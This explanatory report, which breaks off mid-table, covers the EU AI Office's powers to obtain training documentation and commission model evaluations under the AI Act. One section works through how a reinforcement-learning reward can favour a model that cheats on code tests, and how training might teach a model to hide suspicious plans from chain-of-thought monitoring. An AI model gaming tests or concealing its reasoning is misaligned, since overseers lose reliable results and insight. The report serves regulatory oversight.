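# How the EU AI Office can examine the training of general-purpose AI models and commission independent evaluations

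## The AI Office and the models it supervises

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Its authority comes from the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Companies that make these models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and the Commission, acting through the Office, has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from a company, obtain access to a model and appoint independent experts to examine it. The effectiveness of these powers depends largely on whether an outsider can find out how a company trained its model.

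### How a company trains a general-purpose model

The European Commission's page for *Article 3* defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The definition excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The provider is the company or body that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges for it.

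ChatGPT is what the Act calls an AI system, which combines a model with an interface, standing instructions, filters and tools. The model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and the code that combines them with an input to produce an output. Training is the process of setting the weights, which companies usually do in stages.

The first and largest stage is pretraining. The company collects an enormous amount of text (web pages, books, computer code), filters it, and splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The weights start out random. The training program feeds in a stretch of text, and the model outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is close to zero when *p* is close to 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. The program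 adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer is always the next token in the text. This is the "self-supervision at scale" in the Act's definition. The resulting model continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, as if it were continuing an exam paper.

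Fine-tuning uses much the same arithmetic on a far smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers or dangerous requests paired with refusals.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts instead of copying example answers. Each attempt gets a score from human raters, a second model that imitates the raters' judgements, or a program that checks whether a piece of code runs. The training program then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scoring rule can reward behaviour that nobody meant to reward. For example, if code can pass its tests by cheating, training will strengthen cheating.

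Companies mix and repeat these stages. They save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at particular moments, partly to avoid losing weeks of work in a crash and partly to compare versions. A training procedure consists of datasets and filters, code and settings, scoring rules, logs and checkpoints. Most of this stays inside the company. The finished weights contain no readable record of which example or reward produced a given behaviour.

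### One actor with two names

The AI Office is part of the Commission, although the AI Act gives some powers to "the Commission" and others to "the AI Office". Under Article 3, the Office is a "function" of the Commission, and every reference to the Office must be read as a reference to the Commission. According to a note in the decision that set it up (European Commission, 2024), the Office is not a "European Office" in the sense of the EU's financial rules. Officials in the Office do the work, but any decision sent to a company is legally the Commission's, and a company that objects to it must go to the EU courts in Luxembourg.

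This arrangement also keeps national regulators out of the lead role. Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, compares it with the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, which is enforced through 27 national systems. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) argues that having the Commission fine model providers directly avoids the fragmentation that has slowed privacy enforcement. National authorities that need information about a model can ask the Office to request it for them.

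### What providers must do

Every provider of a general-purpose model has four main duties under *Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including its training and testing, and give it to the AI Office on request;
- give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
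- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training.

The first two do not apply to a model under a free and open-source licence whose weights, architecture and usage information are public. This exception does not cover the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. Systemic risk means a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or its possible harm to health, safety, security, rights or society as a whole.

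The law needed some way to decide which models belong in that class, and the lawmakers chose computing power as a first filter. The unit is the floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. The Act presumes that a model has capabilities on a par with the most advanced models if its training used more than 10^25 of them in total. For language models of the usual design, engineers estimate the number as

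training compute ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of training tokens),

where the 6 covers roughly two operations per weight to make each prediction and four to work out the adjustment. A model with 100 billion weights, trained on 17 trillion tokens, comes to about 1.02 × 10^25, just over the line. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission uses a much lower figure, 10^23, as a rough sign that something is a general-purpose model at all, provided it can generate language, or images or video from text. By the same formula, that is a model with one billion weights and the same 17 trillion tokens.

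The 10^25 threshold creates only a presumption. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of knowing that it will, and can argue in the notification that its model does not match the most advanced ones. The extra duties apply from the time the model crosses the threshold, even while the Commission considers this argument. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end when the provider is told of the decision. The Commission can also extend these duties to a model below the threshold by designating it, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, which is a formal warning from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises the Office.

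*Article 55*, in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the Act, sets out the extra duties for this class of model. The provider must test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

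These rules mostly don't apply to a company that adapts someone else's model. The Commission's guidelines treat it as a provider only if the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original model's training, and few companies fine-tune at that scale. Even then, the company has to document only the modification.

### The Code of Practice

Phrases like "state of the art" and "sufficiently detailed" are open to interpretation. The voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, makes them more specific. Its chapters on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53 and are for all providers. A third chapter, on safety and security, corresponds to Article 55 and is only for the few companies whose models carry systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025),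 companies that follow the safety chapter write down in advance how they will identify and measure risks and what level they will accept. They proceed with a model only if its risks stay within that level, and they send the AI Office a report on the model before release.

In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission lists 21 companies and organisations that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta is the most prominent company missing from the list, which also omits the large Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

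Signing the Code gives a company less legal protection than following a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Under the Act, a provider that follows such a standard is presumed compliant on the points it covers, unless someone shows otherwise. The Code carries no such presumption, though a signatory may use it to demonstrate compliance until a standard exists. A company that follows neither must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The practical benefit of signing lies more in how the Office treats signatories. Christoph notes that the Commission, in its guidelines, offers signatories more trust and tells non-signatories to expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones.

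### When the rules apply

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for models that reach the EU market from this date |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties, including by fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 |

The Office promised that, for the year between the first two dates, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. That promise has expired. Older models are still in their transition period, so in December 2026 a provider can be fully answerable for its newest model but not yet for one it launched in the spring of 2025. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) advises companies to work out which of their models are still in transition, and reports that the Office still prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" before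 using its formal powers.

Those formal powers follow a sequence: requests for information (Article 91), evaluations (Article 92), measures the provider must take (Article 93), and fines (Article 101).

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the European Parliament and Council adopted as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act and came into force on 27 July 2026, a week before enforcement began. Most press coverage focused on its delay of the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, until December 2027 and August 2028. The important change for the AI Office is that it now has sole authority over AI systems that a company builds on its own model or on that of another company in the same group, and over AI systems that form part of the very largest online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include critical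 infrastructure, law enforcement and the courts.

For example, the Office supervises ChatGPT because OpenAI makes both the chatbot and the model underneath. If a start-up in Lyon builds a legal assistant on the same model, the French authorities supervise the assistant, while the Office still supervises the model.

When supervising these systems, the Office's officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, seal rooms and question staff. For models, the Omnibus does not change the provisions on systemic risk and providers' duties (Articles 51 to 55), the supervisory powers (Articles 88 to 94), the fines in Article 101 or the 2027 deadline. The Office therefore has an explicit right to inspect a company's offices when investigating its chatbot, but no matching right when investigating the underlying model. The Office may use information from a system inspection only for the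 purposes of the AI Act, which, read literally, include the rules on models. It is an open question whether the EU courts would let the Office inspect a chatbot in order to collect its model's training records.

The Omnibus also removed the Commission's power to give the Code of Practice formal legal approval. The Commission now only publishes its assessment of whether a code is adequate. The lawmakers explained this change by citing the Code's limited legal effect.

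### Evaluations, audits and conformity checks

Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission conduct "evaluations" and appoint "independent experts" to carry them out on its behalf. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the procedural rules in force since 10 August 2026, uses the same terms. "Evaluation" is narrower than "audit", the word news reports often use for the Office's new power over AI companies. The choice of terms seems deliberate, or at least consistent, because the Omnibus explicitly lets the Office appoint "independent external experts and auditors", but only for the AI systems in its new remit.

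An audit is a check of a company's claims or conduct against criteria fixed beforehand, and it ends in a reported conclusion. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to pay for one every year. A conformity assessment is a check on whether a product meets legal requirements, normally before anyone may sell it. Under Article 3 of the AI Act, conformity assessment applies to high-risk AI systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) traces this part of the Act to EU product-safety law and notes that lawmakers added the separate regime for general-purpose models later in the negotiations. A general-purpose model as such does not go through a conformity assessment, and its provider needs no certificate from the Office before release.

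The Commission decides whether to evaluate a model, and may do so either because the provider's documents did not settle whether the provider complies or because it wants to investigate a systemic risk. Article 55 also uses "model evaluation" for the testing that providers must do. *Recital 114*, in the European Commission's edition, allows providers to do that testing internally or through independent outsiders, but these outsiders work for the provider, not the Commission.

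Suppose a provider states that it removed instructions for making nerve agents from its pretraining data. An auditor would check that statement by sampling the dataset and reading the filter's logs, then report whether it holds. A conformity assessor would have no role. The Commission's experts might start by testing how much help the finished model can give with nerve agents, and they could examine the data and the filter only if the Commission had obtained them from the provider. The Commission would use their findings as evidence for its next decision, but would not certify a model that did well.

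## What the Office can learn about training from documents

The easiest way for the AI Office to learn how a company trained a model is to read what the company has written about it. The Office receives some of these documents without requesting them, and one is public, but it has to request the most detailed ones.

### The technical documentation

Article 53 obliges providers to keep technical documentation, and Annex XI of the AI Act lists the minimum it must contain. Part of the list concerns the finished product, such as its intended tasks, its licence and its number of weights. On training, the provider must record:

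- the training methods and techniques, the key design choices, and the reasons and assumptions behind them;
- what it designed the model to optimise for;
- the type, origin, quantity and main characteristics of the data, how it obtained, selected and filtered that data, and how it looked for unsuitable sources and for bias;
- the computing power it used and how long training took;
- the model's known or estimated energy consumption.

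For pretraining, the entry on what the model optimises for will look much the same across companies, because nearly all of them use the next-token penalty. The entry is more informative for reinforcement learning, where the score might depend on passing a test, pleasing a rater or refusing a dangerous request. But the annex covers only the design, meaning what the company intended. A company that meant to reward working code but unknowingly rewarded cheating on the tests could fill in this entry truthfully without mentioning the cheating.

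The data could come from a web crawl, a licensed newspaper archive, users' conversations with a chatbot, or text that another model generated. An official should be able to learn from the entry on filtering what the company removed. A filter for nerve-agent instructions ought to appear in that entry, though perhaps only as one line in a list of cleaning steps.

The figures for weights, data and computing power have to be roughly consistent, since the first two largely determine the third. The energy figure adds no independent information if the provider estimated it from the computing power, which it may do when it does not know the real consumption.

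Providers of models with systemic risk must also describe their testing strategy and its results, their adversarial testing, and the ways they adapted the model, "including alignment and fine-tuning". Alignment here means training meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. These additions matter because much of what makes a model safe or unsafe happens after pretraining.

Annex XI is vague about how detailed the documentation must be. The documentation has to be "appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", but the annex sets no format or length. One company could keep a ten-page summary and another, with a similar model, could keep hundreds of pages, and each could argue that it had complied.

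### The Code's form

The transparency chapter of the Code of Practice contains a Model Documentation Form, which presents Annex XI more like a questionnaire. The European Commission describes the form as an easy way for providers to record what the Act requires. A signatory fills in one form per model, updates it when the model changes, and keeps old versions for ten years after release.

Some of the fields go further than the annex or are more precise. The provider gives the amount of computation as a number and explains how it measured this. It states whether the model derives from an earlier one, so an official can see when part of the training history is in another file or at another company. It sorts its data by origin, with separate categories for web crawls, user data and synthetic data, and describes how it generated any synthetic data. Another field is for evidence of the model's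 identity. For a downloadable model, this can be a hash, a short code that is computed from the model's file and changes if anyone alters the file.

The fields on the training process are less demanding. The provider describes the main stages, and separately explains how and why it made its key design choices. The recommended length for the description is a few hundred words. The form's sample answer covers an entire training run in a few sentences. In it, the model first learns to predict the next word on a large body of text, and then trains on a dataset of human preferences. Many models fit this description, so it would not help anyone tell them apart.

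Each field in the form is marked as meant for the AI Office, for national authorities or for companies that build on the model. Those companies receive their information without the Office's involvement. The Office has to request the information meant for it, and under the Code it should request only what it needs for the task at hand. A company that signs the transparency chapter therefore commits to having the form ready, but the Office could go years without seeing it.

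### The public summary of training content

Providers of general-purpose AI models, including open-source models, must publish a summary of the content used for training. The Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. The summary covers all stages of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning, and is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest exercise their rights.

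The provider names the large public datasets it used, identifies its web crawlers and when they collected data, and states whether it trained on its users' data or on the output of other models. It lists the top 10% of internet domains by volume of content scraped, though small companies can list fewer. For commercially licensed data, it need only disclose that it has such licences. It also describes how it respected copyright holders' opt-outs and how it removed illegal content.

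A newspaper publisher could learn from the summary whether a company had scraped its website heavily, but the summary is much less useful for understanding the model's behaviour. Companies report quantities in broad bands, and the middle band for text runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens, a factor of ten thousand. The template does not require companies to report the proportions in which they mixed their sources or how many times they repeated each one, although developers treat both as important decisions. The summary might also omit the nerve-agent filter, because a chemistry paper can be dangerous but legal.

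Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) notes that many developers had so far published only cursory information about their training data, or none.

### The Model Report

The most useful document on dangerous capabilities is the Safety and Security Model Report, which signatories of the Code's safety chapter send to the AI Office for each model with systemic risk. The chapter's text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025), includes several requirements related to training.

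The company gives a "high-level description" of how it developed the model, including the training method and data, and explains how these differ from those of its other models. It also supplies the model's specification, which sets out the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, and which topics it should refuse to discuss. The specification records what the company was aiming for, so an official who later obtains the scoring rules can check whether they reward the behaviour it describes.

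The company must also describe each safety measure, how it meets the Code's standard, and its limitations. The chapter's example measures include filtering the training data and fine-tuning the model to refuse requests, so the company must describe a nerve-agent filter and its weaknesses. One limitation the chapter gives as an example is that training a model on examples of bad behaviour may make later instances of that behaviour harder to identify.

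In the report, the company also outlines the techniques it plans to use to develop the model over the next six months, including any use of other AI models. It must tell the Office about developments that change the risks more generally, such as a new architecture that greatly improves efficiency, or a chain of thought (the working a model writes out before it answers) that has become harder for people to read.

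The company must also include in the report all test results relevant to systemic risk, an explanation of how it ran and scored the tests, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The Office can ask for more. These samples show only what the finished model did, and the company does not have to attach any of the documents the model learned from or any of the attempts that earned a reward during training.

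Signatories normally provide the report by the time they release the model, without redactions unless their own national security laws require them. They can have up to 15 more business days if the Office considers that they are acting in good faith and they send an interim report immediately. The interim report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and how the model changes the wider risk landscape, but it need not describe the training. The Office could therefore wait three weeks after a major release for a description of how the model was trained.

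After release, the company updates the report when something undermines its case for safety, for example when further training changes the model's capabilities. For its most capable models, it also sends an update at least every six months, with some exceptions.

| Document | Who produces it | When the Office receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Annex XI documentation | Every provider, except of some open-source models | On request |
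| Model Documentation Form | Signatories of the transparency chapter | On request |
| Summary of training content | Every provider | On publication, like everyone else |
| Safety framework (the company's general risk procedures) | Signatories of the safety chapter | Within five business days of its adoption |
| Model Report | Signatories of the safety chapter | By release, or up to 15 business days later |
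| Initial report of a serious incident | Signatories of the safety chapter | Within 2 to 15 days of learning of the model's involvement, depending on the harm |

The table does not fully apply to companies outside the Code. They must still notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk and report serious incidents, but only the Code requires a Model Report. Meta has not signed the Code, so the Office has to ask it for comparable information about its models. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must submit the report but has not agreed to use the documentation form.

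### How the Office asks for more

Article 91 allows the Commission to demand the documentation that a provider keeps under Articles 53 and 55 (SpringLex, *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*, 2024). The Commission can also demand "any additional information that is necessary" to judge whether the provider complies with the Act.

That phrase is broad enough that it can cover training logs, which record how the penalty or the score changed during training and when engineers changed the settings. It can also cover samples of the data, the code that scored the model's attempts, and the results of internal tests, including tests on checkpoints that the company never released. The power covers information as well as existing documents, so the Commission can ask questions that the company has to answer in writing. Article 91 does not require the Commission to suspect an infringement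 first.

The word "necessary" limits requests to information connected to a duty that the provider has. This connection is fairly easy to show for a model with systemic risk, because Article 55 obliges the provider to assess and reduce risks that arise during development, which it can hardly do without examining its own training process. A provider of a smaller model has no such duty. The Commission could still ask it for logs to check a compute figure, or for data samples to check its copyright policy, but a demand for its complete reinforcement learning records would be harder to justify.

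Every request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information the Commission wants, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Having to specify the information protects the company, but it also makes requests harder to write. An official who asks a company to "describe your reinforcement learning" will receive a long written description. To get evidence, the official has to request something specific, such as the scoring code for a particular set of tasks over a particular period, and must already know that it exists. It makes sense to read the Annex XI documentation first and use it to decide what to ask for next.

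Only the provider has to answer a request under Article 91, either directly or through its representative. Its lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains responsible for what they send. The Commission cannot use Article 91 to question the cloud company that rented out the chips, the contractor whose staff rated the answers, or an engineer who has left. The Digital Services Act, by contrast, lets the Commission request information from other businesses that may know about a suspected infringement. People outside the company can still come forward voluntarily. The Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on others' models, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026).

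Before it sends a request, the Office may begin what Article 91 calls a structured dialogue with the provider. Officials can use it to find out what records exist and what the company calls them, so that they can write a precise request. They may also get the answer during the dialogue and not need a request. But the warning about fines comes with the formal request, so the Office has good reason to include an important question there even if someone has already answered it in a meeting.

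The scientific panel can also prompt a request, though the Commission can decline to send it. The panel has to justify its need for the information, and access must be necessary and proportionate for its work. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that the panel acts through a rapporteur, a member who handles the matter, with the authorisation of at least a third of its members, or 20 of the 60 experts. A qualified alert, the panel's formal warning, needs a simple majority, so it is easier for the panel to ask for information.

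### The first requests

The Commission first used this power three weeks after it became available. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, dates the first requests to 24 August 2026. On 26 August, Euractiv quoted Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, as confirming that the Commission had acted that week.

Virkkunen described two groups of recipients. The Commission sent questions about safety and security to some developers of the most advanced models, whom she did not name, and left out others because it had already been in close dialogue with them over the previous months. It also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright law, including some that had not published the summary of training content and some that had not answered informal questions about copyright. GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail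 security and copyright practices* (2026) combines the two groups and reports that over 30 providers received requests on both subjects. Virkkunen's account is more specific and probably more reliable, and it is consistent with Mätzler's account that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

The safety questions covered how companies protect their models and physical infrastructure so that neither a person nor an AI can steal a model. The Commission also asked how much access companies give external evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor the use of a model after release.

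Virkkunen returned to the subject on 9 October, when she opened a meeting of the scientific panel. The European Commission had convened the meeting to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models, the difficulty of monitoring models, and AI systems that help to build their successors. She told the panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. She now described the security questions a little more broadly, including whether companies run models in environments that the models cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). In Dublin on 14 October, she summed up the subjects as "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

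By this account, the first round contained little about how companies train their models. She listed questions about security, external evaluators, monitoring and copyright, the last of which concern where the data came from. She listed none about what the companies reward in reinforcement learning, or how they make their models refuse dangerous requests. This choice of subjects is understandable after a summer of security incidents, about which the Commission later sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. Mätzler notes that the documents were titled "Simple request for information". EU competition law uses the same term for a request that comes before a binding one. Euractiv describes a similar process here, in which the Commission can send a new request if a company does not reply, and the company risks a fine if it does not answer that one either.

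### What a description of rewards leaves out

The company under examination writes all of these documents, except any outside reports it attaches. In November 2026, civil society organisations including The Future Society and Pour Demain complained in an open letter to EU leaders that the law's most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as computing power and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

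Dishonesty is only part of the problem. Suppose a provider made this entry in its documentation, and every word of it was true:

> After pretraining, we trained the model with reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The reward combined the results of automated tests with a score from a model trained on human preferences.

An official can learn from the document that the company used reinforcement learning and that programming was among the tasks. Part of the reward came from automated tests, which a model can cheat, and part from a preference model, which may favour an answer that merely sounds good. The official now knows to ask what the company did about each weakness.

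The entry does not reveal which behaviour the training favoured. Write the reward as

*R* = *T* + *a* × *P*,

where *T* is 1 if the code passes the tests and 0 if it fails, *P* is the preference score between 0 and 1, and *a* is the importance the company gives to preferences. Imagine that the model makes two attempts at a task it cannot solve. In one it admits that its code does not work, so *T* is 0, but the honest explanation earns a *P* of 0.8. In the other it writes code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. That gives a *T* of 1, and the preference model, which finds the code a bit odd, gives a *P* of 0.3.

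| Importance of preferences (*a*) | Reward for admitting failure | Reward for cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.9 |

Training pushes the model towards cheating when *a* is below 2 and towards honesty when it is above 2. The provider's entry is true in both cases.

Many other facts could change the Office's conclusions. The company may have blocked access to the tests, making cheating impossible, or changed *a* halfway through training. The preference model may have read the model's chain of thought along with its answer. If so, the training may have taught the model to keep suspicious plans out of its written reasoning, and the company may have unknowingly made its own monitoring less reliable.

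The Commission could use Article 91 to ask for the value of *a*, the scoring code and a thousand scored attempts. The Office would learn far more from the reply than from the original entry, and a false reply could lead to a fine. But the company would still search its own files and pick the attempts, and whether an outsider can confirm its account is a harder technical question. If its engineers never looked for cheating and did not keep the attempts, the company could answer every question honestly and the Office would still not find out whether training had rewarded cheating.

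## How the Office orders and runs an evaluation of a model

If a company's documents leave an important question unanswered, the Commission can examine the model itself under Article 92 of the AI Act. The Commission's procedural rules set out how it gets access. The Office needs a legal ground and must consult the member states. The Commission then adopts a decision specifying what the company must give access to and by when.

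### Grounds for an evaluation

*Article 92*, in the European Commission's edition, allows the Office to evaluate a model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, if the information the Office gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The Office may also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate that risk.

The Office can evaluate any general-purpose model on the compliance ground, but it has to ask for documents first. Suppose the provider of a model with systemic risk has sent its scoring code for programming tasks but did not keep the model's attempts. The code shows that cheating on the tests would have earned a reward, but not whether the model learned to cheat, so the Office could reasonably find the information insufficient and test the finished model. For a smaller model, whose provider has no duty to assess such risks, the same ground would cover narrower questions,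 such as whether the model has the number of weights stated in its documentation.

The risk ground requires neither an earlier request nor suspicion that the company has broken the law, so the Office could in principle go straight to an evaluation of any of the most capable models. It probably won't do this often. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission still calls its informal dialogues with companies "a first tool of choice".

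On either ground, the Office must first consult the AI Board, made up of member state representatives. The Board's opinion is not binding, and Article 92 sets no deadline for it. National authorities can ask the Commission to evaluate a model or to request information on their behalf.

### How the scientific panel raises an alert

The scientific panel can push for an evaluation by sending a qualified alert. Under *Article 90* (European Commission edition), it may send one when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for being classified as a systemic-risk model. The alert must give the provider's point of contact, describe the facts and explain the panel's reasons.

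*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure for the panel's alerts. Members can start preparing an alert on their own initiative, and if three of them want a hearing with outside parties to gather evidence, the chair can have one organised. Once a majority of the panel has voted to send the alert and the alert is complete, the Office has two weeks to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model, ask for measures or close the alert. If the Office asks for more information to complete the alert, the two weeks start later. If it decides to act, it first informs the Board, and three members of the panel advise the Commission on what to do.

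An alert therefore obliges the Office to make a decision, but not to evaluate the model. The Office can also evaluate a model without an alert, because Article 92 mentions alerts as a typical reason for investigating a systemic risk, not as a condition.

The panel's main difficulty is getting evidence. It cannot demand documents itself, and when the Office obtains some on its behalf, only the few members assigned to the task may read them. Most alerts will probably rely on published research, incident reports and tests that members can run on the public version of a model.

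The two articles also differ in scope. The panel can raise an alert about a dangerous capability in any general-purpose model, but the Office can use the risk ground only for a model with systemic risk. If the panel warned about a small model that was unusually good at designing toxins, the Commission would have to designate it as a model with systemic risk, or request documents and find them insufficient, before the Office could evaluate it.

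### The access decision

As with a request for information, the Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the company. This dialogue covers the company's internal tests, safeguards and other procedures for reducing risk. Article 92 does not give officials the power to choose who represents the company.

The access decision must contain the same formal details as a request for information, and must also give reasons. The European Commission's procedural rules also require it to specify the technical means, tools and components through which the company has to provide access, and the conditions of access. There is no standard deadline. A company can ask for an extension before the deadline expires, but must give reasons, and the Commission considers whether a delay would harm the investigation.

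The decision can also set minimum technical requirements for performance, latency (the delay before the model responds) and throughput (how many requests it can handle in a given time). These details can determine whether an evaluation is possible at all, because some of the most worrying behaviours are rare. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of its runs, the chance of seeing this at least once in *n* independent runs is

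1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The evaluators need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs. At 1,000 runs an hour, this takes 30 hours. If the company limits them to 20 runs an hour, it takes about two months, and the company may have replaced the model by then.

In the nerve-agent case, the Commission might issue a decision ordering the company to provide, within ten working days, a version of the model without the filter that blocks chemical questions, at 1,000 runs an hour, and access to the weights on the company's own servers. The Commission has to justify each item, because the rules require the access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". Evaluators might need the unfiltered version to find out whether the model can explain how to make a nerve agent, but they would be unlikely to need the code for its voice feature.

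### How far the access can go

Article 92 itself mentions only application programming interfaces (APIs), "further appropriate technical means and tools", and source code. The procedural rules are much more specific. They give these examples of access that the Commission may request:

- an API, through which the evaluators' programs send inputs to the model and receive its outputs;
- "internal access", which the rules do not define, but which probably means the versions and tools that a company's staff use and its customers don't;
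- the source code;
- the weights;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model, meaning the servers and the software around it;
- the ability to inspect and modify the state of the system while someone interacts with it, for example to read the model's internal calculations halfway through an answer and change them.

Under the rules, the access may include, but is not limited to, "all levels of access granted to ...". Read literally, this wording lets the Commission ask for a combination of permissions that no single employee has. The employee standard is also useful in a dispute, because a company will find it hard to claim that it cannot safely let anyone read the model's internal calculations if its own researchers do so every day.

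The company must also make sure the access is free of "technical or other constraints that materially impede" the evaluation. An ordinary account has many such constraints. For example, someone who asks a commercial chatbot fifty questions about nerve agents can expect refusals and may well lose the account. The company would have to exempt the evaluators from these refusals and account bans, and probably from any contract terms that forbid probing the model for weaknesses.

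More unusually, the Commission may require the company to disable logging that could track the Commission's access, to the extent necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. If the company could read the evaluators' questions, it could train the model to answer those questions well, and a second round of testing would reveal little about the model's general behaviour. It could also work out what the Commission suspects. Companies have a serious security objection, because the same logs help them notice when someone is stealing a model. The phrase "to the extent necessary" leaves room for a compromise, such as a log that records how much data leaves the server but not what the evaluators typed.

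These provisions are valid only as far as Article 92 supports them, since the Commission cannot use procedural rules to give itself powers that the Act does not contain. Article 92 seems fairly likely to cover access to the weights, because "further appropriate technical means" is a broad phrase and the weights are the central part of the model. It is less clear whether the article covers training records.

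### Are training records part of the model?

To judge how a company trained its model, evaluators would want the training data, the training code, the logs and the earlier checkpoints. Neither Article 92 nor the procedural rules mention any of these by name, so evaluators' access to them depends on whether "access to the general-purpose AI model" includes them.

There are decent arguments that the Commission's access for an evaluation extends to training data and logs. It can request the same access as employees, and some employees can open those records. The company also has to give access to "all the elements" of the model that the evaluation needs. If the purpose is to find out whether training rewarded cheating, the training records are the obvious place to look.

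But these are elements of the *model*, and a dataset is something a company uses to make a model. The Act treats the two separately elsewhere. For high-risk AI systems, Article 74 explicitly gives authorities access to the "training, validation and testing data sets" and covers source code in a separate paragraph. The lawmakers could have named training data in Article 92 too, but they named only source code. A company's lawyers would start with this comparison, which is a strong argument that Article 92 does not cover datasets.

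Whether an access decision covers training records probably depends on the kind of record. Training code, including the code that scores the model's attempts, is source code in the ordinary sense, although a company could argue that Article 92 means only the code that runs the model. Checkpoints are a less clear case. Each one is a complete set of weights, and the Commission's guidelines treat everything from the start of the main pretraining run as one model's lifecycle, which suggests that an early checkpoint is an earlier version of the same model. The argument against including checkpoints is that the company put only the final version on the market. Training data and logs most likely fall outside an access decision, unless the courts read the employee standard very broadly.

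The Commission can still request data and logs under *Article 91* (European Commission edition). For a model with systemic risk, the Commission's safest course is to send an Article 91 request alongside the access decision, so that the company cannot refuse a record by arguing that the Commission asked for it under the wrong article.

When the Office requests information, the company searches its own files, whereas evaluators with access can look through a system themselves and follow up anything odd. Size also matters for pretraining data, since 17 trillion tokens of English text, at roughly four bytes each, come to 68 terabytes. Officials would therefore ask for a sample, and would have to either specify how the company should draw it or accept the company's choice.

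### No power to search offices or question staff

Under EU competition law, Commission officials can arrive unannounced at a company's offices, copy files, seal rooms and ask staff to explain what they find. With permission from a national court, they can search managers' homes. The Digital Services Act gives the Commission similar powers over the largest online platforms, and lets it demand explanations of their algorithms during an inspection. Under both laws, it can interview anyone who agrees to talk.

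The AI Act's provisions on supervising models contain no explicit power to inspect a company's premises. Mishcon de Reya's *Section 5* lists the titles of Articles 88 to 94, which cover enforcement, monitoring, alerts, requests for information, evaluations, measures and the procedural rights of companies. The closest is Article 89, which lets the Office take "the necessary actions" to monitor compliance. EU courts expect a clear legal basis before officials enter private premises, and this phrase is probably too general to provide one.

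The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's copy of the amending law, includes powers to inspect premises, order companies to keep records, and impose daily penalties on companies that resist, but lawmakers wrote these powers for AI systems.

| Power | Models | AI systems under the Office | Largest platforms | Competition cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect premises | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
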